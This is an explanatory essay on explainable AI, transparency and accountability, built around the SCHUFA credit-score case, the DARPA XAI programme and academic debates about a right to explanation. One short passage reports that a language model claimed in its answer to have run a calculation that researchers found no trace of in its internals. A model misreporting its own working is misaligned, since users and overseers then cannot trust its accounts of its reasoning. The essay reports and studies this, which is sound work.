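# Explainable AI, users' need to understand AI systems, and the limits of transparency for accountability

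## What do explainability, transparency and accountability mean?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to a given audience, such as engineers, regulators or the people affected by a system's decisions. Much of the public interest in it comes from the hope that if people can find out why a system produced a harmful output, they can also find out who should be held accountable. The example of a refused loan shows why explanation, transparency and accountability need to be distinguished, although people often use the words interchangeably.

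In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper from vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. SCHUFA's scores predict whether someone will repay, based on how a group of people with similar characteristics has behaved.

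In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) describes how OQ, who had been refused a loan, asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors behind the score and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions. The lender could not have helped much either, because, as the German court that referred the case pointed out, lenders do not have the information SCHUFA withheld. OQ wanted to know why she had been turned down and who would answer for it if the score was wrong, but each company could say the other was responsible. The CJEU partly addressed this problem by ruling that such a score is itself an automated decision when a lender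 draws heavily on it.

### Why a model can be a black box to its own makers

OQ could not see how the score worked because a company would not show her. Disclosure would have solved a good part of that problem, but it helps much less with a modern neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image recognition.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets these numbers automatically by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its outputs, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Engineers choose the design, the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model applies. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) contrasts this with ordinary software, such as a delivery app that lets a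 customer tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. Generative AI systems, in a phrase Amodei takes from a colleague, are "grown more than they are built", and anyone who looks inside one finds billions of numbers whose purpose is not obvious.

Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI developer that hopes to sell explainability to industries that need it, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But a company has little obvious commercial reason to admit that it does not understand its own product, and independent assessments support the admission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output. Models spread information across many of their internal units, which makes it hard to isolate the part behind a given behaviour. Research on those internals has made progress. Anthropic found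 more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, though Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more.

A black-box model is one in which people cannot follow how the input leads to the output, even if they can see every parameter. Because SCHUFA kept the workings of its old score secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a black-box model.

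### Explaining an output and describing a system

One response is to use a model simple enough in form for a person to follow directly, which is what "interpretable model" means here. SCHUFA moved to such a model in 2026, with a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points and that it presents as the first completely transparent credit score in the world. The score is the sum of the points a consumer gets on twelve criteria, so anyone who has the points table and their own data can calculate it. According to PwC Legal, the previous method used roughly 250 data points. Under the new one, it says, a consumer with no payment disruptions on file gets 264 points for that alone.

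The alternative is to keep the black box and explain its output afterwards with a separate method, which is called post-hoc explanation. The explanation can be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a contribution to the output (for example, a recent missed payment accounts for most of the low score). It can also be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the output (for example, the application would have passed with one fewer open loan).

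A post-hoc explanation can be clear and sensible and still misreport what happened inside the model. The twelve-criteria table does not carry this risk, because its explanation is the calculation itself. An explanation that accurately reports what the model did is called faithful. Language models can give unfaithful explanations when users ask them to describe their own working. Fortune (2025) quoted Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, on a model that claimed in its answer to have run a calculation. The team found no evidence of that calculation when it inspected the model's internals.

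Even a faithful explanation of one output leaves out most of what OQ might want to know, such as how often the score is wrong, who approved it for use, and whether anyone at the lender had the power to overrule it. Those are facts about the whole system and the organisations around it. Transparency here means the availability of all such information about a system, its makers and its use, including explanations of single outputs.

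The new SCHUFA score shows how much these can differ. Its formula is open, and the company says consumers and businesses now see the same number. But SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only about 25 percent of the businesses that had used its older industry scores have adopted the new one. An applicant can therefore work through every point of the open score while the lender bases the decision on a different one, and no explanation of the open score would reveal this.

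### Developer, deployer, user and affected person

Disputes of this sort often involve four parties. The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that applies it to a task. The user operates the system or acts on its output. The affected person is someone about whom others use the output, whether or not that person ever uses the system.

In OQ's case, SCHUFA was the developer, the lender was the deployer, and OQ was the affected person. If an employee read the score and sent the refusal, that employee was the user. The roles can overlap. Somebody who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms is both user and affected person, and a bank that builds its own scoring model is both developer and deployer.

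Real arrangements often involve more parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, separates the providers who supply a base model from the integrators who build an application on it. Both count as developers in the terms above. The review also treats overseers as a separate group. It notes that providers update models after release and that deployers change the instructions and documents they feed in. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running the following week.

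Each party knows different things. A developer can describe the training data but may not know that a particular lender uses a score as an automatic cut-off, and that lender may know nothing about the data.

### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

"Accountability" has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 different conceptions of it. Writers on AI often start from a narrower definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In his *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor is accountable to a forum if it must explain and justify its conduct there, if the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and if the actor may face consequences.

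In this definition, the actor can be a person or an organisation. This matters when many people contributed to an outcome, because a court can hold a company to account without first establishing which employee did what. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, so publishing a document for the general public does not count. The actor must also be under a formal or informal obligation, so it cannot choose whether to come forward.

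The actor has to explain its *conduct*, whereas the usual XAI method explains how a model got from an input to an output. Such a method might list the factors that lowered OQ's score. An account in Bovens's sense would instead explain people's choices, such as why SCHUFA picked those factors and why the lender relied on them.

Account-giving usually has three stages. The actor first tells the forum what it did. The forum then questions the actor, and can challenge both the information and the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum may pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences belong in the definition, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from simply providing information. Consequences can include fines, court orders,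 resignation or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may only expose a failure and leave parliament to apply pressure. Cranefield and Oren add that the outcome may be a repair, such as correcting the error or compensating the person harmed.

In OQ's case, SCHUFA gave her some information, so part of the informing stage on this list took place. She could ask questions, but SCHUFA did not accept that it had to answer them, and her disapproval had no consequences for it. She needed a forum. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who declined in June 2020 to order disclosure, and she then went to court. At each step the issue was who could compel whom to answer, rather than the lack of a better technique for explaining scores.

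The new score shows why Bovens asks for justification as well as explanation. The formula is public, yet consumer advice centres still collected complaints about it between March and May 2026. vzbv describes people who lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider. One man with more than 300,000 euros in liquid funds and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. Another complainant wanted to know what their home had to do with their finances. The table of points shows how many points people lose for a recent move, but not why a move should count, which is for the people who chose the criteria to justify. Others could not work out which factors had lowered their score, so publishing the formula does not make the score clear to everyone. The federation's advisers chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases do not show how common such complaints are.

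Accountability usually depends on transparency but requires more. Bovens calls open information a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not a sufficient one, since it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any specific forum. In *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024) use a distinction from Wieringa. Transparency amounts to "see for yourself how it works", while accountability requires somebody to explain how it works and why. Cranefield and Oren summarise Jonathan Fox's review of the evidence on public institutions, which concluded that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily generates the other. An institution that only releases existing information offers opaque transparency. Soft accountability begins when others can demand answers, and hard accountability requires the power to sanction or compensate.

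### Moral responsibility and liability

Accountability also differs from blame. Suppose a bank's head of lending has to appear before a supervisor because a scoring system turned down thousands of sound applicants. The head of lending is accountable for the refusals, but may have done nothing wrong. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, notes the view that people can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artefact does without being responsible for it. Lechterman also describes philosophers who hold that nobody can be accountable without first being responsible. Bovens's definition fits the first view better, because it is about who owes an account, and the forum judges blame afterwards.

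A person is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. A clerk who enters a false default on a neighbour's file out of spite is blameworthy even if nobody finds out and so no forum asks the clerk to explain it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty for a harm. In many legal systems, a manufacturer must compensate a person injured by its defective product even if every employee took proper care.

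Philosophers usually give control and knowledge as the two conditions for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a standard reading of the control condition, on which the person must have been able to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John freely presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John meets the control condition, but if he took the button for a light switch, or had no idea that Mary was there, it seems wrong to blame him.

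Philosophers disagree about exactly what John has to be aware of. The plausible candidates are what he is doing, why it is wrong, what its consequences might be and what he could do instead. Some philosophers hold that he must have foreseen this particular kind of injury, while others think it is enough that he expected someone might get hurt. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm, whether or not he did. If John ignored a sign above the button or threw away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault, and so he bears some blame for what he did in ignorance.

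Automated decisions can make both conditions harder to meet. A loan officer who must follow the score has little control over a refusal. An officer who can override the score but sees only a number may not know enough to notice a problem. The developer controlled the system's design but has never heard of the applicant. When nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

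Explanations seem an obvious remedy because they could give some of the missing knowledge to the loan officer before a decision and to a court after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that liability for harm caused by AI systems is harder to assign because researchers cannot reliably explain what models do. It also lists obstacles of another kind, including undisclosed information about how companies manage risk and the spread of responsibility across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The claim to test is that a better explanation of what a system did makes it easier to determine who is accountable for it.

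## What is explainable AI research trying to achieve?

Explainable AI (XAI) researchers first wanted to help people working with a system decide whether to believe it. They took on other aims as the field grew. Accountability, or finding out who should answer for a harm, came late and was rather loosely connected to the other aims.

### From expert systems to the DARPA programme

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning its builders had written medical specialists' knowledge into it as several hundred if-then rules. A doctor who doubted a recommendation could ask for the rules behind it. This explanation was faithful because those rules had produced the recommendation, but it did not show why the specialists believed them.

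Expert systems were expensive to build and worked poorly in situations their rules did not cover. Machine learning produced far more capable systems, but without the readable rules. In 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began planning a programme to make the new systems explainable too. The work ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

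In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe the aim as AI systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Someone who trusts a system more after every explanation, including explanations of its mistakes, does not trust it appropriately. The intended users were people such as an intelligence analyst whose software recommends some activity for further investigation. Gunning's (2017) programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that such a user might ask the machine, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?", but none about the people who built the system or chose to use it.

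The programme's managers assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, are easy to follow but were often less accurate than deep neural networks. DARPA therefore funded work on better interpretable models as well as on ways of explaining black boxes. Some results went against the assumption. Turek, the programme's last manager, reports in a presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that a team at Berkeley used algorithms designed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right parts of a picture. The check raised accuracy slightly, from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on photographs of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

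About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that didn't. This is weak evidence of success, since people can like an explanation without making better decisions because of it. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. According to Turek, explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging because the programme aimed for appropriate trust.

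In one study, radiologists used a system for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The system explained each classification by showing similar images from its training data. The radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had a collapsed lung. They had learned how the model behaved, which is a kind of understanding but is different from being able to diagnose the patient.

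Another Berkeley team let people advise a self-driving car through written rules, which raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone. Perhaps users care more about being able to correct an AI system than about hearing its reasons. The DARPA programme also ended without a single method that suited everyone. Its researchers found that AI systems would have to adapt their explanations to the audience, as a doctor does when explaining a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a review board.

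### A definition that depends on the audience

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) make fitting an explanation to its audience central to their definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions to the field. They call an AI system explainable, for a given audience, if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. They thought DARPA's wording was too narrow because it mentioned understanding and trust but left out purposes such as fairness.

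Under this definition, whether a model is explainable depends on the audience. The survey's example is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weighs several factors to estimate a probability. A statistician can read the model directly, while a lay audience may need charts to understand it. The complaints about SCHUFA's public formula are consistent with this definition.

The definition is weak because it requires clarity but does not mention accuracy. A simple, convincing but false account might make a model's functioning *seem* clear to its audience. Elsewhere in the survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopt a description of explanations as both accurate and comprehensible, but their own definition leaves out accuracy.

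They then sorted the literature by what researchers hoped to gain from explainability, and identified nine goals. The table shows how many papers they list under each goal. Many papers appear under several goals.

| Goal | Meaning | Main audience | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Giving people information about what the model does and how its task relates to their own decision | Everyone | 111 |
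| Transferability | Showing where a model's limits lie, so that people can reuse it or its findings on another problem | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | Letting non-technical people take part in developing and improving a model | Product owners, managers, affected people | 31 |
| Confidence | Showing how stable and reliable a model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
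| Fairness | Exposing bias in the data or in the relations that lead to a result | Affected people, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Giving grounds to expect that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected people | 9 |
| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model and respond to it | Domain experts, affected people | 8 |
| Causality | Suggesting possible cause-and-effect relations in the data for further testing | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
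| Privacy awareness | Revealing what private information a model may have captured | Affected people, regulators | 1 |

Informativeness is by far the most common goal, partly because it is so broad. Most papers with this goal aim to extract information about the relations inside a model. Trustworthiness, which DARPA treated as central, appears in only nine papers. Privacy awareness appears in one, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it almost forgotten. The counts cover researchers' stated goals up to 2019, so they don't measure whether the explanations achieved those goals. They suggest that the field developed mainly around the needs of people who build and study models. Fairness, the goal closest to the interests of someone like OQ, appears in fewer than a third as many papers as transferability.

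The goals can also conflict, so a more detailed explanation is not better for everybody. Someone who wants to know what personal data a model has absorbed needs to see inside it, but the same access may let an outsider recover private information about the people in the training data. Attackers can use explanations to find the smallest change to an input that will fool a model. A company may also regard what its model has learned as confidential, as SCHUFA did with the factors behind its old score.

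### Where accountability comes in

Accountability is not among the nine goals. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss it near the end of the survey, alongside fairness and privacy, as a principle of responsible AI, their name for a set of conditions that organisations should meet when they use AI in practice. Such lists usually include explainability as a separate principle, and it appears in 28 of the 32 sets of AI principles in a review they cite. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues firmly hold that XAI "does not suffice on its own".

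Guidelines from the European Commission divide accountability into four parts. The first is auditability, which means that internal or external auditors can assess the algorithms, the data and the design process. The second requires organisations to identify, report and minimise harmful effects, and to protect whistle-blowers who raise concerns. The third requires somebody to make a reasoned and documented choice when two requirements conflict, and to remain accountable for it. The fourth is redress for people who suffer unjust effects that nobody foresaw.

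Barredo Arrieta and colleagues connect XAI to only two of these parts. Explanations can help auditors and regulators understand a system, and can help reveal discrimination, which makes harmful effects easier to report and reduce. The survey draws no comparable link to trade-offs or redress. The omission is significant because those two parts depend most on people's duties. An explanation might have revealed a wrong entry in OQ's file, for instance, but she would still have needed someone with an obligation to correct it. Under Bovens's definition, XAI can supply material for the stage at which an actor informs a forum, but it does not create the forum or give it any power.

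### Explainability as the foundation of responsible AI

Four years later, in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) made the much stronger claim that responsible AI could not exist without explainability. Earlier frameworks had treated explainability as one pillar of responsible AI among several, but Baker and Xiang argue that it is the foundation for all the others. They derived six pillars from 18 frameworks and guidelines by academics, governments and companies: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. For each pillar, they collected studies in which explanations had helped.

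Baker and Xiang's evidence on fairness is among their best. In one study, researchers used LIME, a feature-attribution method, to examine models that predicted whether young offenders would commit another crime. They found that the models relied largely on fixed characteristics such as sex and nationality when these were available. Models with access to those characteristics were also more likely to wrongly label men and foreigners as future reoffenders. Baker and Xiang call the explanations essential to revealing the bias, but the difference in error rates came from ordinary fairness statistics, which anyone can calculate by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group. LIME helped show where the disparity came from, which is valuable to someone trying to fix the model.

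A study on safety also used performance tests to find the most reliable model and an explanation to suggest why it was more reliable. Researchers tested three models that recognise traffic signs through faulty cameras, with problems such as a broken lens or ice. LIME showed that the most reliable model drew on features spread over a larger part of the image. The researchers suggested that a local defect was therefore less likely to hide everything the model needed.

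The claim that XAI is a foundation fails for privacy. Baker and Xiang concede that XAI supports privacy only indirectly. They cite studies in which explanations remained meaningful after engineers added noise to the data or trained a model without pooling different institutions' records. These techniques protect privacy whether or not anyone explains the model, so the studies show only that privacy and explanation can coexist. Some attacks that reconstruct training images were even slightly more likely to succeed against models with a certain type of visual explanation.

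The argument that explainable AI (XAI) supports accountability depends on an unusual definition. Baker and Xiang define accountability as ensuring that *a model* can justify its decisions, and they also require channels for appeals and remedies. If the model must provide the justification, a method for explaining models is indispensable. Their examples follow this pattern. One is a series of explanation methods for credit scoring, intended to satisfy regulators. Another is a proposal to use XAI to investigate a crash in which a self-driving car swerves to avoid one vehicle and hits another.

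A credit model cannot be the actor in Bovens's sense, though, because it cannot pay a fine or resign. Baker and Xiang report that official principles in the United States, China, India, Japan and Australia focus on holding people accountable for AI systems. They read the European guidelines as aimed at the AI itself, but that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's requirement that a decision-maker answer for trade-offs. Their studies support only the conclusion that explanations help developers and auditors in many ways, which does not establish that explanations are a foundation.

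### The call to move beyond XAI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of about fifty from universities and companies, call for a change of paradigm and want researchers to abandon a large part of explainable AI. They take DARPA's aim of user trust as the field's main purpose and criticise post-hoc explanations of complex models that are meant to build that trust. They do not criticise interpretable models, and they accept that explanation tools help engineers find faults.

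Part of their case is empirical. They cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on language models' answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They argue that developers, who were not DARPA's main audience, have benefited most, while children and people with little education or digital experience have benefited least. They also cite Robert Hoffman's analysis of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman found that explanations improved understanding most when the user and the system could interact and adapt, but that few systems allowed this. His finding fits DARPA's result with the self-driving car, and it is stronger evidence against one-way explanations than against explanations in general.

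Some argue that an accurate explanation of a large neural network is too complicated for most users, while an explanation simple enough for them omits or distorts what the network did. This is a real difficulty, but its severity depends on the question. A person may need only one fact about a decision, which a short explanation can state accurately.

A more ambitious argument, from Afroogh and colleagues, is that the whole approach contradicts itself. Researchers explain a black-box model, M1, by building a simpler model, M2. If M2 matches M1 completely and faithfully, people can understand M1, so it is no longer a black box and the explanation is superfluous. If M2 does not match M1 completely, the relation between the two is itself opaque, and researchers need a third model, M3, to explain it. A complete M3 would make the other two unnecessary as explanations, while an incomplete M3 would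 require a fourth model, and so on without end. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that XAI must either eliminate itself or fall into an infinite regress.

Both halves of this argument fail. A street map leaves out most of a city, but nobody needs a second map to explain it. People need to know where the map is unreliable, and they can find out by comparing it with the streets. Engineers can similarly compare M2 with M1 on many cases, though matching outputs do not prove that the two models reach them in the same way. If a complete explanation makes a black box understandable, the explanation has succeeded, and there is no contradiction. Some explanations also involve no second model. If a lender says that an applicant would have been approved with one fewer open loan, the lender can check this by running the original model on the altered application. The statement may be true even though it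 leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

The paradox is persuasive partly because the paper defines XAI as using an explaining model that is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, so XAI fails by definition.

Afroogh and colleagues are more persuasive when they warn that people mistake explanations of a model for explanations of the world. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults might use age even if age has no relation to default, because age can help it remove age-related variation from more informative data. A feature attribution could then rank age as important, and a reader might wrongly conclude that age affects whether people repay. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had similarly warned that models learn correlations and cannot establish causes by themselves. This confusion could be dangerous for a doctor looking for the cause of a disease. It matters less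 to a rejected loan applicant, who has good reason to ask how the model used her age whether or not age affects repayment.

Afroogh and colleagues mainly propose verification in place of explanations for end users. Experts in a field would test a system against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify it for particular uses and keep checking it. Other people would rely on those experts, much as patients take acetaminophen (paracetamol) although scientists do not fully understand how it works. They also propose theoretical work on when an AI output counts as knowledge, interfaces suited to different groups of users, and research for developers on how models work internally. Much of this is continuous with XAI. Tailored interfaces, for instance, follow from a definition of XAI that depends on the audience.

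Verification has an advantage over explanation for systems of AI agents, in which several models call each other and outside tools in an order nobody fixes beforehand. An explanation of one model's output may miss a failure that arises between agents. Afroogh and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant records of what the agents did and rules that the system enforces while it runs. With such records, an investigator could reconstruct what happened without understanding every model involved.

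Certification could also make accountability easier in one respect, because the experts who approve a system are identifiable people whom a forum can question. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge risks, including bias among the experts, delays, and capture by powerful interests. But they criticise XAI more harshly, calling the accountability it offers in some high-stakes settings "worse than useless" because it can make a system seem open while it stays opaque and biased. They see explanations as a possible way of avoiding scrutiny, whereas Baker and Xiang see them as the means of holding AI to account. Either outcome is possible, depending on whether someone independent checks the explanation and can act on what they find.

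The comparison with medicine does not cover every reason people want an explanation. Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. That may be true of a tool that detects tumours, but a credit score could predict repayment perfectly and still penalise people for moving house, and those people could reasonably ask the lender to justify it. Even where accuracy is the only concern, a regulator certifies a system on its average performance over many cases, so an applicant like OQ cannot use the certificate to find out whether something in her own file was wrong.

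## Why do people want to understand AI systems?

People usually want to understand an AI system because it would help them achieve another goal. A doctor wants to treat the right patient, and a rejected borrower wants the loan. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) bases a model of explanation on this idea. The model covers regulators as well as the four groups described earlier, which are developers, deployers, users and affected people. Under this model, an explanation succeeds if it satisfies an interest that one of these five groups has in the system.

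### From an explanation to a satisfied interest

In this model, a person's interest prompts the search for an explanation. An explanation method produces information about the system, which helps the person understand it, and that understanding affects whether they get what they wanted. Circumstances influence how well the information leads to understanding and how much that understanding helps.

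Suppose hospital software warns that a patient recovering from surgery probably has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor on duty wants to know whether to believe the warning. A feature-attribution method shows that the patient's fast heart rate accounts for most of the risk score. The doctor remembers giving the patient a drug that speeds up the heart, and realizes that the drug, rather than an infection, may have triggered the warning. She orders a blood test to find out. Without the explanation, and with six other patients waiting, she might not have had time to make the connection.

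The process can fail at any step. The attribution may be wrong about what the model did, or the doctor may not know about the drug. Even if she understands the warning, a rule may require her to follow it. Understanding the system may also not be enough, as the radiologists in DARPA's study showed.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish between the substantial and epistemic sides of satisfying an interest. Someone who cares about fairness wants the system to be fair (the substantial side) and wants to be able to tell whether it is (the epistemic side). An explanation that exposes discrimination helps only with the epistemic side until somebody fixes the system.

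They also claim that understanding is crucial for satisfying people's interests in general. This is too strong if it means that those people must do the understanding themselves. A borrower benefits when an auditor finds and corrects an error in her score, even if she never hears about it.

### What different people need to know

The groups differ in what they already know as well as in what they want. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) rate developers high on technical knowledge but low on knowledge of the field where the system is used. They rate doctors and bankers the opposite way. Auditors have medium knowledge of both, and patients and customers have little of either. These ratings are rough, since someone with a chronic illness may know a great deal about it, but they show why an explanation written for an engineer can be useless to a patient.

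A doctor using an AI system needs information about one patient, in medical terms she can compare with her own examination. She also needs to know when the system tends to fail, so she doesn't waste time checking everything it does or trust it so much that she stops questioning it.

A regulator has to judge an AI system's effect on everyone. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) gives the example of a lender that requires a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same credit. Each refusal might look reasonable by itself, so a regulator has to compare how the lender applies its criteria across the population.

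Gig workers, who take individual jobs such as deliveries through an app, deal with the same system every day. It may decide which jobs they get, how much they earn and whether they can keep working. An explanation of one decision would tell them little about how the company manages them. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) therefore recommends that companies keep a public register, in non-technical language, of every algorithm that affects how they treat workers. The campaign group wants each entry to cover:

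- what the algorithm is for, and why the company preferred it to other options
- whether its output is advice or settles the matter
- how much each input counts, at least as high, medium or low
- where the data come from, such as the app, customers or data brokers
- what authority and training the people who oversee its decisions have

Some inputs are themselves the output of another algorithm. If a driver gets fewer jobs because of a "risk score", for example, Privacy International wants the company to explain how it calculates that score, so that the label does not hide the data underneath. If an AI system uses inputs that nobody can describe in ordinary words, the company should say so, explain how it built the system, and show how it checks the results for bias. Because the register would be public, workers and their representatives could use it in collective bargaining. These are a campaign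 group's proposals, drawn from years of investigating such companies, not a measurement of what most workers want.

A refused applicant may need different explanations at different times, depending on whether they are planning a new application or deciding whether the lender treated them fairly. Taylor imagines being turned down for a mortgage and hearing that the system considered the application risky, which gives the applicant nothing to act on. It would be more useful to hear that a lack of long-term loan history made the difference, because the applicant might be able to build one up. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, they would also need to know why loan history matters. It could be a sign that someone uses credit responsibly, or it could merely be common among wealthy people, which would be a less fair basis for refusing a loan.

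### Wanting an explanation and being able to use one

Much of the literature on these needs relies on researchers' own ideas about what other people want. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that present XAI as indispensable for satisfying some interest. When a publication did not specify whose interest it was, they assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. They list 78 publications that connect XAI with trust, the most common interest, but only 11 tested the connection and only two found clear support. Accountability has even less evidence behind it, since 23 of the 25 publications that link it to XAI did not test the link. These figures are from 2021, but they show how widely researchers had accepted the accountability claim with little evidence.

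Researchers have seldom asked affected people in depth what they want to know. Schmude and colleagues (2024) explore this question in *Information That Matters* and point out that it is hard to design explanations for such a diverse group, which includes "AI novices" with little technical literacy.

Complaints about AI systems give some idea of why people want to understand them. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes a model called IMPACT, which Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and belonged to a private company, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they were unable to explain. A list of influential inputs would not have given her the justification she wanted.

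When Indiana piloted automated decisions about welfare eligibility, some applicants received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have phoned their caseworker, who might have told them that a signature was missing. "Now they don't have anyone to call," said Vi Simpson, a state senator. The case suggests that some people would rather have someone to ask than a better notice. But complaints come from people who are already unhappy, so we can't tell from them how many others want an explanation.

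People may also get the explanation they want and be unable to act on it. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against it. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would probably never have complained.

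Designers can make this problem worse by leaving users out. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that early research rarely involved people in evaluating explanations. As a result, users often could not understand the explanations well enough to use them. So even if most people in a survey said they wanted explanations, that would not show that providing them helps.

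### The moral case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, whatever the law says. On her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, and a proposed right has to pass three tests. It must protect an important interest that many people share and that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

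The interest in this case is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected afterwards. Josef K., the main character of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this. The police arrest him without telling him the charge, so he could not have avoided breaking the law and cannot show that he is innocent.

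Planning and correction depend on each other. It makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a profession if an error you cannot correct might exclude you from it. For Vredenburgh, this matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers. The right to an explanation does not apply when little is at stake, so a streaming service would not have to explain why it recommended a film.

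Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision to be able to challenge it. Evidence that the decision was wrong can be easier to provide, but non-experts often cannot recognise it. For instance, some employers use credit scores to judge whether applicants are trustworthy. A rejected applicant might learn that her credit score was the problem but not know what the employer took it to show, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores measure trustworthiness.

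The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind therefore differ from what most XAI methods produce. To plan ahead, people need to know the relevant rules and what generally helps someone meet them, such as the habits that make borrowers more likely to repay. To influence the rules or correct a mistake, they need to know the rules and the main reasons for them. Neither purpose requires a record of every step the computer took.

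A debt-collection system used by the Australian government shows how useful it can be to know the general rule a system follows. To find people who had received too much in benefits, it spread their yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a seasonal worker earns 26,000 dollars in six months, then has no income for the other six and claims benefits. The system would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she claimed benefits, and might conclude that she owed money. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing exactly how the system had processed their own files.

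That system followed a simple rule, but a neural network may not have a rule that anyone can state. Vredenburgh suggests explaining a simpler model that approximates the network. This is the weakest part of her argument about cost, because she accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and people might receive a false explanation if the two models treat their case differently. Her fallback is to restrict the use of the network. When a high-stakes decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, she thinks institutions should not use a procedure whose rules people have no opportunity to understand.

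### Does a right to explanation create a double standard?

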